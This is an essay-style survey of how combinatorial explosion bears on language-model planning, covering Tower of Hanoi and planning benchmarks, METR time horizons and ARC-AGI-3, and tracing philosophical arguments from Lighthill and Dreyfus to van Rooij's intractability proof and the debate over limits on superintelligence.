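One objection was that the answers could be too long. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, and one for 13 disks takes 82,000, which is more than the 64,000 that Claude and DeepSeek could write. But the collapse came at eight disks, where a solution takes only about 2,600. Lawsen acknowledges that this is well below the limit and suggests that models stopped early, citing an answer in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the list too long. Shojaee and colleagues reply in a revised version of their paper that, with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around the 40th of 255. A model that only stopped early would leave an unfinished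 list with no wrong moves, so output limits explain little of the collapse at eight disks.

The objection about River Crossing was correct. Shojaee and colleagues had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that a boat for k people can take n pairs across only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1. Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible cases, but the failures on the solvable puzzles with three pairs remain.

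Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Their accuracy was very high, with answers under 5,000 tokens, but Lawsen ran too few trials to give a firm figure. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning. Both points seem right to me, and they suggest that the models could recall the procedure but could not reliably carry it out move by move.

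A constant error rate per move doesn't fit the results either. If a model made a mistake about once in 40 moves, it would finish the 31 moves for five disks less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved that puzzle. The models must have made more mistakes per move when there were more disks. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a sharp collapse on the same puzzle and attributes it to the difficulty of keeping track of the position. Its tests include the newer GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

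### Carrying out a known plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) removed planning from the task. They gave each model a list of common words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model got a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of making no errors in 15 turns when it answered without reasoning.

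The models also became less accurate as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier conversation to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. Models made more new errors at turn 100 when more of the earlier totals were wrong. Larger models were no less affected, but the Qwen3 reasoning models kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong.

In another test, each model had to add up the numbers assigned to a list of words in one answer. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words with at least 80 percent accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would be about 99.99 percent accurate per step and Gemini about 99.81 percent. That difference would hardly show up in a test of single steps. The task is easier than most long plans, however, because a model can add the numbers in any order.

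Splitting a task into small steps can make execution far more reliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports solving the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system generates one move at a time, discards answers that show signs of error, and collects votes until one move leads by a set number, k.

Voting works well because the chance of a wrong decision shrinks exponentially with k. Suppose each vote is right 99 percent of the time, the votes are independent, and all wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. The odds in favour of the right move are then 99^k to 1. With k = 3, the system would make about one mistake in a million moves. With k = 4, it would have about a 99 percent chance of making no mistakes in a million moves, using just over four votes per move. The method requires that each step can be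 posed separately, as in the Tower of Hanoi, where the next move follows from the position. It also requires independent errors. If the same error affects most votes, more voting makes the wrong move more certain to win.

### Formal planning problems

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, compared language models with planning programs that search. (They are a different group from the Correa and colleagues who studied how people choose subgoals.) They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, some with as many as 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and any valid plan counted, however long. Each planning program had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. The table includes Scorpion Maidu, the strongest of the three programs.

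| Domain (45 problems each) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | 45 | 45 | 30 |
| Childsnack | 44 | 38 | 23 |
| Miconic | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Blocksworld | 34 | 21 | 29 |
| Transport | 30 | 27 | 33 |
| Floortile | 25 | 10 | 21 |
| Rovers | 16 | 14 | 31 |
| Sokoban | 15 | 15 | 22 |
| All 360 problems | 245 | 205 | 234 |

Language models have improved a lot, since GPT-3.5 solved none of these problems and GPT-4.1 solved 20. But Gemini's lead over the planning program Scorpion Maidu comes from Spanner and Childsnack, two domains where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions. Without them, Scorpion Maidu leads by 181 problems to 156. In the blocks world, Gemini often put every block on the table first, a shortcut that avoids most of the search. Sokoban has no such shortcut, and Scorpion Maidu solved 22 problems there to Gemini's 15. Scorpion Maidu also ran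 on a single processor core, while the models needed large clusters of graphics chips.

Corrêa and colleagues then replaced all the names in the problems with random strings, which doesn't affect a planning program because the search tree stays the same. The number of problems Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fell only from 245 to 231, but GPT-5's total fell from 205 to 152 and DeepSeek-R1's from 157 to 93. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognized four of the domains, including Sokoban, from their structure alone. In the four it never recognized, it solved almost as many problems as before, so memory of familiar puzzles can't account for all of its success.

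In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) found a larger effect on much easier problems. They used only problems that a layer-by-layer search could solve within a small budget. As they renamed more of the blocks world's terms, a language model's success rate fell from 67.5 to 40 percent. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its actions were badly written or impossible in the current state. Its difficulties therefore depended on the problem's wording as well as on the search.

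Even a Sokoban test may involve hardly any search. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) uses a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. The only plan is to keep walking in the same direction, so the model just has to write the right number of moves. Accuracy fell consistently once a solution needed more than 25 moves. Monti and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a basic limit on planning ahead, but they also note that a small chance of miscounting at each step would produce much the same decline. The second explanation is more convincing, because Corrêa and colleagues report that GPT-5, one of the models tested in *SokoBench*, produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps in Miconic, a lift-operating task.

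Two other studies support separating the two difficulties. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) presents evidence that judging single actions and working out which states are reachable are distinct abilities, and that planning requires both. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) tested agents, which are language models that act in an environment over many turns. Matching the software that carries out a plan to the type of plan raised success from 48 to 92 percent on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The same change raised success on software repairs only from 36 to 44 percent, so most of the failures there had some other cause.

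### Spending more computing on an answer

Developers can improve a trained model's answers by letting it use more computation on each question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists longer reasoning, repeated attempts, search over partial solutions and checking among the ways to do this. The improvement varies greatly with the method and the problem.

Longer reasoning helps most with execution. In Sinha's addition test, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer directly, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed more than 100. But in Shojaee's puzzles, ordinary models given the same number of tokens as reasoning models did as well or better on the small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, and neither kind solved the largest.

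*Parcae* (2026) measured the returns from extra loops more precisely in looped models, which are experimental models that pass data through the same layers repeatedly. Each extra loop reduced prediction error by less, with little gain beyond roughly the average number of loops used in training. Ordinary reasoning models work differently, so they may not show the same pattern.

Repeated attempts help if something can recognize a correct one. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^k. When q is 5 percent, 14 attempts give about an even chance and 45 give about 90 percent. But q may shrink exponentially with the length of the plan. At 99 percent accuracy per step, only about one attempt in 23,000 would get through 1,000 steps without an error. Correcting errors along the way then takes much less computation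 than starting again. Without a checker, the system has to choose among the answers by vote, and Sinha and colleagues found that voting on complete answers improved results only marginally.

A model can also hand the search to another program. Monti and colleagues cite an earlier test in which OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10 to 12 percent of Sokoban problems on its own and about 43 percent with external planning software. In their own corridor test, the planning program could easily solve such puzzles, but it brought only modest gains because the model still had to describe the map correctly.

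A language model can also write part of the solver. In *LeanPlan* (2026), language models write heuristics for a planning program, along with proofs that those heuristics never overestimate the remaining distance to the goal, as A* requires. This guarantees that the resulting plans are the shortest possible, which a language model can't do by reasoning alone. The model writes the heuristic once, and a program that uses much less computation does the searching.

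### METR's time horizons

Puzzles are a narrow test, so the research organization METR tests AI models on longer practical tasks, mostly in software. It times human experts on each task and fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as the human time rises. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the human time at which the curve predicts a 50 percent success rate.

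In January 2026, METR (2026) used an updated set of tasks and estimated this horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. In May, METR estimated it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

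METR has published several other reasons for caution. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) says that a model's true horizon could typically be about half or twice the estimate, with more uncertainty for recent models. Horizons are also 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling error, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. Leaving out publicly available tasks reduced the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40 percent. Correcting errors in the human times might lower the leading models' horizons by a further 30 percent or so, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent.

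Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed a simple explanation for the shape of the curves. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, as in radioactive decay. A model with a 50 percent horizon of one hour would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks, and its 80 percent horizon would be about a third of its 50 percent horizon. But METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons.

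Ord later concluded that the risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. But according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), the curves can't establish this, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent's half-life is 10 minutes on half the tasks and 100 minutes on the other half. Its overall 50 percent horizon is then about 26 minutes and its 80 percent horizon is about 6.4 minutes, a quarter as long, even though the risk stays constant within every task. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to run the same tasks many times and record when each run fails.

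Time horizons measure how long tasks take people, not how deep a search the tasks require. An eight-hour task may consist of many routine steps with few choices, or of one hard idea that takes little work to carry out. A model can therefore double its time horizon just by making fewer mistakes.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to discover both the rules and the goal of an unfamiliar interactive environment. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning and memory among the abilities the benchmark should test. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level, including exploratory ones, with a human baseline. A system that solves every level therefore still gets a low score if it explores at length first.

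People can solve all the environments in ARC-AGI-3. In the paper's April 2026 version, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported 30.16 percent for Claude Opus 5 in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

The two scores differ because the model was run with different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes each observation to the model, sends back its action and manages how much of the earlier game the model can still refer to. The lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which it treats as the fair basis for comparing models. The higher score comes from a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 percent is therefore a much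 better measure of progress between models than the rise to 99.9 percent. The 37-point gap also shows how much a model's performance on a long task can depend on the software that manages its memory.

The score counts actions in the environment, not the computation used to choose them. A system that examines millions of possibilities before each move can score as well as one that finds the right move immediately, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system had found a way to search efficiently.

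### Why scores don't reveal a growth rate

The same problem affects planning benchmarks in general. Suppose a model is allowed 64,000 tokens and solves problems of up to 20 steps. Its method might need 1.74^d tokens for a problem of d steps, or it might need 160 × d^2. Both formulas give about 64,000 tokens at 20 steps, so both methods would produce the same score. With ten times as many tokens, the exponential method would reach only 24 steps, while the quadratic method would reach 63.

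Distinguishing them requires measuring how much computing one model needs for the same success rate at many problem sizes. This is easy with a chess engine, which counts the positions it examines. A language model's tokens are a much rougher measure, since one token may complete a long calculation and another may only add a comma. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) comes closer than most tests by tracking the number of tokens as problems grow. It reports that this number rose linearly until the model abruptly began to fail, but leaves open whether other leading models behave the same way. Linear growth would be expected from a model following a learned rule and would be surprising from one writing out a search of b^d sequences. However, it doesn't show how much computing the model would have needed to solve the larger problems it failed.

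## The dispute over whether intelligence is computation

Neither people nor good programs examine every possible plan. Since the 1960s, critics of AI have used the combinatorial explosion to argue that thinking can't be computation, while some of the field's founders based their theory of intelligence on it.

The dispute mixes two claims. One is that a computer could do whatever an intelligent person can do. The other, which philosophers call computationalism, is that human thinking is a form of computation. A chess engine that beats every grandmaster supports the first claim, at least in chess. It is weak evidence for computationalism, because a machine can outperform people without working the way they do.

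### Lighthill's report

In 1972 the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill, who had never worked on AI, spent two months surveying the field for Britain's Science Research Council. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and several replies. Lighthill described 25 years of disappointment and singled out researchers' failure to recognize the implications of the combinatorial explosion as a general cause. A program that reasons from a store of knowledge has to combine pieces of it, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the store. There are 161,700 ways to pick three facts out of 100, and about 167 billion ways to pick three out of 10,000.

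Lighthill thought combinatorial explosion had already defeated programs that tried to prove theorems by logic alone. The programs that worked relied on heuristics, meaning stored human knowledge about a particular kind of problem, so he credited the programs' intelligence to people. Chess programs played at the level of an English county club player, but people had written their evaluation functions, and the computer contributed only speed, reliability and obedience. A general-purpose problem solver seemed to him "as remote as ever". According to an introduction to the archived report, the report caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders, which lasted almost a decade.

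The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied in the same volume that AI researchers had known about the explosion for years. He thought AI would be dull if computers could become intelligent through huge searches alone. John McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, added that the field had recognized the problem from the beginning, and that "heuristic" normally means a device for reducing the explosion. He also disagreed about chess, arguing that when a program went wrong, it had usually failed to examine an important line, so choosing what to search mattered more than the evaluation function.

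Lighthill's general forecast held up fairly well, since nobody built a general-purpose problem solver in the twentieth century, but his specific forecasts were less accurate. He considered recognizing handwritten characters completely out of reach, but by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques. In 1983 Ken Thompson's Belle became the first chess machine to earn the US master title, mainly by searching fast. This also contradicted McCarthy's expectation that master-level play would require a flexible way of giving programs general patterns.

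The argument that heuristics are borrowed human intelligence was plausible in 1973. Even Sutherland conceded that no one could yet see how to make a program create its own heuristics, though Arthur Samuel had published a checkers program in 1959 that adjusted the weights in its own evaluation function. The argument no longer holds for board games, because AlphaZero learned to judge positions by playing against itself. A program needs knowledge to cope with combinatorial explosion, but it may be able to learn that knowledge without people supplying it.

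### Dreyfus and "zeroing in"

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had attacked the field earlier and more deeply. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) argued that writing intelligent behaviour as a computer program leaves out three human ways of handling information: fringe consciousness (a background awareness of things outside the focus of attention), the ability to tell the essential from the incidental, and a tolerance for ambiguity.

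Dreyfus's main example was chess. Newell and Simon had recorded a player thinking aloud, who noticed that an enemy rook was undefended and then worked through ways to attack it. A program can imitate this second step, which Dreyfus called counting out. But the player had first "zeroed in" on the rook without listing the other features of the board, and Dreyfus thought no search through alternatives could explain that. He divided intelligent activity into four types and believed digital computers could manage only two. He thought progress on the other two, which included chess and everyday language, would require a completely different sort of computer, and that the brain was the only existing example.

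The MIT mathematician Seymour Papert answered Dreyfus in an essay, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He accused Dreyfus of believing that no algorithm could do something because he could not imagine how one would. He also found Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess entirely confused. A chess program called MacHack beat Dreyfus in 1967, which amused his critics but proved little, since he was an amateur.

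De Groot's studies of chess masters support Dreyfus's description of how people play. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained plays very well without an explicit search, so Dreyfus was right that strong play doesn't have to come from counting out alternatives. But the network runs on an ordinary digital computer, as a long series of multiplications and additions, so such a computer can zero in, contrary to what Dreyfus concluded.

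A defender of Dreyfus could reply that he was attacking programs that apply explicit rules to explicit symbols, and that nobody can find such rules in the network. That reading is fair, and he was later more sympathetic to neural networks, though he doubted that they would generalize as people do. But on that reading, his argument is an objection to only one style of programming.

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus considered whether a computer could instead simulate the physics of the brain, and he cited Bremermann's limit to suggest that this might take more computation than physical law allows. The amount of computation depends on how much detail the simulation needs. Weather forecasters get useful results without tracking every molecule of air, and nobody has shown that thinking depends on every molecule in the brain.

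### Search as the core of intelligence

In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Any physical system can take only a limited number of steps in a limited time. If the possibilities grow exponentially, it has to choose which ones to examine, and Newell and Simon held that intelligence consists largely in choosing well. They wrote that the task of intelligence is "to avert the ever-present threat of the exponential explosion of search". Searching a lot is therefore not a sign of intelligence, since a better problem solver needs less search.

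Allen Newell and Herbert Simon put forward two hypotheses. The broader one is that a physical symbol system, a machine that builds and changes structures made of symbols, has everything general intelligence requires, and that anything generally intelligent is such a system. The other is that these systems solve problems by heuristic search, generating possible solutions and modifying them step by step.

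The idea grew out of Simon's earlier work on economics. Economists usually assumed that people compare all their options and pick the best. In the 1950s, Simon argued that nobody has the information or the computing power to do this, and he proposed a theory of bounded rationality instead. People often "satisfice", meaning they take the first option that is good enough. If one house in 20 would suit a buyer, she will view about 20 on average, whether the city has a thousand houses for sale or a million. To be sure of getting the best house, she would have to view them all.

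Simon later distinguished substantive rationality, which is choosing the action that best serves one's goals, from procedural rationality, which is deliberating sensibly given one's limits. A chess player who analyses a position carefully and still picks a losing move has been procedurally rational. For problems as large as chess, Simon thought a theory of behaviour has to describe the procedure, because nobody can work out the best choice.

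Bounded rationality is well supported, but it doesn't establish computationalism, because every finite decision-maker has to avoid combinatorial explosion, whether or not it is a computer. Some physical systems reach good solutions without anything most people would call a search. For example, a soap film stretched between pegs settles into a short network that connects them, though not always the shortest one.

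Newell and Simon presented their hypotheses as empirical claims that could turn out to be false. They cited working programs as evidence that symbol systems can be intelligent. They based the stronger claim, that only symbol systems can be intelligent, partly on studies of human problem solving and partly on the lack of an equally detailed rival account. Neural networks have since become a serious rival. Training a network could be described as a heuristic search through possible settings of its weights, but that search would happen during learning rather than thinking.

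The psychologist Steven Pinker used the explosion more directly to support computationalism. *The Language Instinct* (1994) uses an estimate that a speaker who stops partway through a sentence could continue it with about ten different words on average. That makes 10^20 possible 20-word sentences, which would take about 16 trillion years to hear at five seconds each. People understand sentences they have never heard before, so they can't be relying on a memorized list. They must have a finite system that combines words into meanings.

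This is a strong argument against a list, but it helps less in deciding what the finite system is. A set of grammatical rules could produce new sentences, and apparently so could a neural network. Language models produce sentences that nobody wrote before, though their programmers gave them no grammar.

In *How the Mind Works* (1997), Pinker also discussed combinatorial explosion in reasoning. An intelligent system has to work out the consequences of what it knows, but only those that matter. He retold a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett about a robot that has to fetch its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build another robot that deduces the consequences of its actions. It proves that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and the bomb goes off as it starts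 on a proof about how many turns the wheels will make. A third robot, designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, sits outside the room listing thousands of things to ignore.

### Checking beliefs and judging relevance

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak put a number on the difficulty in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). Philosophers had often assumed that a rational person's beliefs must be consistent. One way to check this is a truth table, which has one row for every combination of true and false. Three independent statements need eight rows, and 138 need 2^138, or about 3.5 × 10^41. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks one row in the time light takes to cross a proton. In 20 billion years, it could manage only about 138 statements. (With the current value for the size of a proton, it would be 136.)

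Cherniak's computer checks one row at a time. Lloyd's ultimate laptop, which performs many operations at once, could check 2^138 rows in less than a nanosecond if each took one operation. But more hardware soon stops helping. Even the 10^120 operations that Lloyd gives as the limit for the universe would be enough for only 398 statements, and people surely have far more beliefs than that.

However, the truth table is only one algorithm, and the programs that solve large logical formulas don't use it, so its size doesn't show how hard a typical set of beliefs is to check. Checking consistency is also NP-complete, which is a more general difficulty, but NP-completeness concerns the worst cases.

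Cherniak concluded that a rational person has to make some of the useful inferences and notice some of the contradictions, but not all of them. Dividing beliefs into compartments makes this manageable. Checking 138 statements in 13 groups of ten and one group of eight takes only 13,568 truth-table rows, though it misses any contradiction between groups. People seem to miss connections between compartments too. Cherniak noted that before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that mould left clear spots in their cultures and that clear spots meant no bacteria were growing. They didn't conclude that the mould might be releasing something that stopped the bacteria.

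Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who had done much to develop computationalism, came to think it could not explain how people judge relevance. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), he argued roughly as follows:

- A computer processes a symbol according to that symbol's own structure. This is a local property, which the computer can read without consulting everything else it has stored.
- Relevance isn't local. The belief that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but makes no difference to a plan to drive there.
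- Comparing every belief with every other would take far too long, and a heuristic for skipping most of them works only if the thinker can tell when it applies. That is another judgement of relevance.

Fodor had earlier illustrated the problem with an invented property. A particle is a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on, so switching on the fridge changes a fact about every particle in the universe. A robot should ignore such facts, but its designer would have to specify in general which facts are relevant.

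Web search engines are a counterexample to the assumption in Fodor's argument that a property that depends on the whole system requires a search of the whole system each time it matters. A page's importance can depend on links all over the web, but an engine can calculate it in advance by repeating a simple local step, in which each page passes a share of its score to the pages it links to. When someone types a query, the engine looks up the matching pages in an index. This kind of relevance is much cruder than the kind Fodor had in mind.

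Language models come closer, because the standard design compares each token with the tokens before it. The effect of a sentence about the wind can therefore depend on whether an earlier one mentioned sailing. Each pass of this kind over a text of 10,000 tokens needs about 50 million comparisons, but the number grows only with the square of the text's length. So a feasible computation can be sensitive to a large context. It may still miss connections that a person would notice, and Fodor could have said that he was discussing a different kind of computation.

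How well people solve the problem also matters. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that Fodor never claims people always judge relevance perfectly, and therefore classifies Fodor's argument as a conjecture that human-level thinking may be intractable. If people judge relevance only approximately, as Cherniak's example of the microbiologists suggests, a computer only has to match that approximation.

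### Specialized modules

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, thought that the explosion favours a computational mind with many specialized mechanisms, often called modules. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), they imagined someone who chooses among 100 actions every minute. After two minutes there are 10,000 possible sequences, and after an hour 100^60, or 10^120, Shannon's number for chess. Only a tiny fraction of these sequences would help an animal survive and reproduce. They argued that a mind with only general-purpose methods could never find them, and that natural selection must therefore have equipped people with modules for problems such as choosing a mate or detecting cheats.

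The calculation rules out a mind that considers every sequence, but it doesn't show where the guidance comes from. AlphaZero used the same learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and developed separate knowledge for each. A general learning method can therefore produce specialized skills.

Tooby and Cosmides have a good answer to this example. AlphaZero needed 44 million practice games, and an animal that had to learn by trial and error which snakes are poisonous wouldn't survive enough trials to learn. Evolution can spread the trials over millions of lives. This is a reason to expect some innate guidance where mistakes are fatal and the problem has stayed the same for a long time. It is a weaker reason to expect a module for every kind of problem, and no reason to expect one for chess.

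Fodor accepted that perception is modular but denied that the whole mind is. A module for detecting cheats has to run when someone is making a deal, so something must first recognize the deal. That mechanism has to consider situations of every kind, which makes it less specialized than the module it serves. Modules reduce the work of solving a problem, but the mind still has to work out which problem it is facing.

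### The tractable cognition thesis

Some cognitive scientists use complexity theory to test particular theories of what the mind computes, rather than to ask whether it is a computer. Marcello Frixione argued in 2001 that a theory of human thinking is implausible if it requires people to solve an intractable problem. Iris van Rooij developed this idea in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008). The usual version of the thesis limits the mind to problems solvable in polynomial time, which van Rooij considered too strict. A problem that is intractable in general may be easy when some feature of it stays small, and people may mostly face such cases.

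Suppose a host has 100 possible guests, some of whom can't stand each other, and wants to drop as few as possible so that no quarrelling pair remains. This problem is NP-hard in general, but if dropping five people is enough, the host can solve it quickly. One person in each quarrelling pair must go, so the host picks any such pair, tries dropping each person in turn, and repeats with the pairs that remain. After five steps there are at most 2^5 = 32 combinations, compared with 75,287,520 ways to pick five people out of 100. The running time grows exponentially with the number of people dropped, but only slowly with the length of the guest list.

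The thesis can guide psychological experiments. Many psychologists explain perception and reasoning as Bayesian inference, in which the mind updates the probabilities of its beliefs as evidence comes in. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact Bayesian inference is NP-hard in general, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating it is also NP-hard. A theory that says the brain approximates therefore still has to specify which restricted cases people can handle. Experimenters can then test whether people struggle with the others.

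Some critics object that the brain works in parallel, but parallelism helps little against exponential growth. If each of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons could examine a separate possibility, together they could handle only 36 more yes-or-no choices than a single neuron could. A better objection is that complexity theory describes what happens as problems grow, while people often deal with small ones. Someone choosing among combinations of four items has only 16 to consider and doesn't need an efficient method.

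The thesis assumes computationalism, so it can't be evidence for it. A successful test would show that one computational theory is better than another.

### The claim that nobody can learn human-like intelligence from data

Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of sceptical arguments about language models depend on a claim about learning. Sceptics who make these arguments accept that a computer could produce human-level language but deny that a model could learn to do so from a feasible amount of data. In the most ambitious version, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* to have proved that creating human-like AI through machine learning is intractable.

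Van Rooij and colleagues accept computationalism, the view that thinking is computation, but object to the inference that engineers can therefore soon build a thinking computer. Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants a program, no larger than a certain size, that behaves like a person. She can collect error-free examples of how people behave in different situations and use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

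The standard she has to meet is very low. Let B be the set of possible behaviours and B_s the ones a person might show in situation s. A program that picks at random is right with probability |B_s|/|B|. If two behaviours out of 100 would be human-like, that is two percent. Dr. Ingenia's program A only has to satisfy

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where n is the length of the description of a situation and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Her method doesn't even have to find such a program every time, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than that.

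The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a small, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara had shown in 2022 that this is intractable, under standard assumptions. The rest is a reduction:

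1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method.
2. Treat the bit strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and run her method on them several times.
3. Test each resulting program on fresh examples. If the best one clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists. If none does, there is no pattern to find.
4. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so the fast learning method can't exist.

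Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and they call such systems "decoys". They expect a decoy to be wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks. They also argue that engineers can't avoid this result by building a mind piece by piece, because a fast way of making and joining the pieces would also be a fast way of making the whole mind.

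### Replies to the proof

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the second step of the proof uses the wrong data. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on examples of human behaviour, but the reduction runs it on the bit strings from Perfect-vs-Chance, which could follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate quickly. A method might learn human behaviour well and fail completely on those strings. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every pattern of this kind, which theorists already knew.

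Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics doesn't change, so the proof would also show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks have done it well since 2012. By the same reasoning, a program couldn't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

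The objection is convincing because human behaviour is highly structured. A person's chess moves, for example, nearly always obey the rules of chess, and a learning method can exploit regularities like that. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logical formula hard to solve because formulas in general are hard. If each clause in the formula has only two variables, a program can solve it quickly.

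Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they gave Dr. Ingenia perfect data and a low standard. But a simplified problem gives a lower bound only if it is no harder than the original in any respect, and theirs may be much harder because it requires the method to cope with arbitrary patterns.

One possible repair to the proof relies on the fact that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes patterns that nobody can learn from examples, such as the output of a secure code. Guerzhoy replies that the data might then include the working on the paper, which would make the learning much easier. If the data leave out the working and the secret key, failing to predict the result is weak evidence about intelligence, because other people couldn't predict it either. A repaired proof would also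 need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI is possible, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable.

Even a repaired proof would describe only what happens as n grows without limit, like the theorem on n × n chess, but situations in ordinary life are limited in size. Today's language models predict human text far better than chance, but for the same reason, their success can't refute a claim about arbitrarily large n.

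Guerzhoy has also raised a broader difficulty for anyone who thinks the mind is physical. Physical processes on Earth produced people, so if producing beings with human-level language is an intractable problem, he argues, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He finds it easier to doubt that P and NP are different than to believe that something so unlikely happened.

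A third possibility follows from his own criticism of the proof. An intractable problem can have easy cases, and evolution had to deal with only one. Its success shows that a physical process can produce human intelligence in about four billion years. Engineers can't infer from this how long they would need, but they can start from examples of intelligent behaviour, which evolution didn't have.

Other critics no longer rely on combinatorial explosion. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that general AI is mathematically impossible because people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. They reject the principle, used by many defenders of AI, that a computer can simulate any physical process. They also argue that test scores are unreliable because the training data often includes the questions.

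The concern about test scores is reasonable, but it applies to some tests more than others. Corrêa and colleagues generated their planning problems from scratch, and the best model solved most of them even when all the names were scrambled. The argument from complex systems would matter most for a machine that had to predict exactly what a particular person will do. An intelligent machine may not need to do that, just as Stockfish beats grandmasters without modeling how they think.

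## The argument that search costs limit superintelligence

Other critics accept that a machine could think, but use the combinatorial explosion to argue that it could never become vastly more capable than people. Their argument has four steps:

1. Important tasks, such as designing drugs or improving AI itself, contain search problems whose cost grows exponentially with their size.
2. No method escapes this growth, however clever it is.
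3. Each further gain in ability therefore multiplies the resources needed.
4. A superintelligence would therefore be only modestly better than people.

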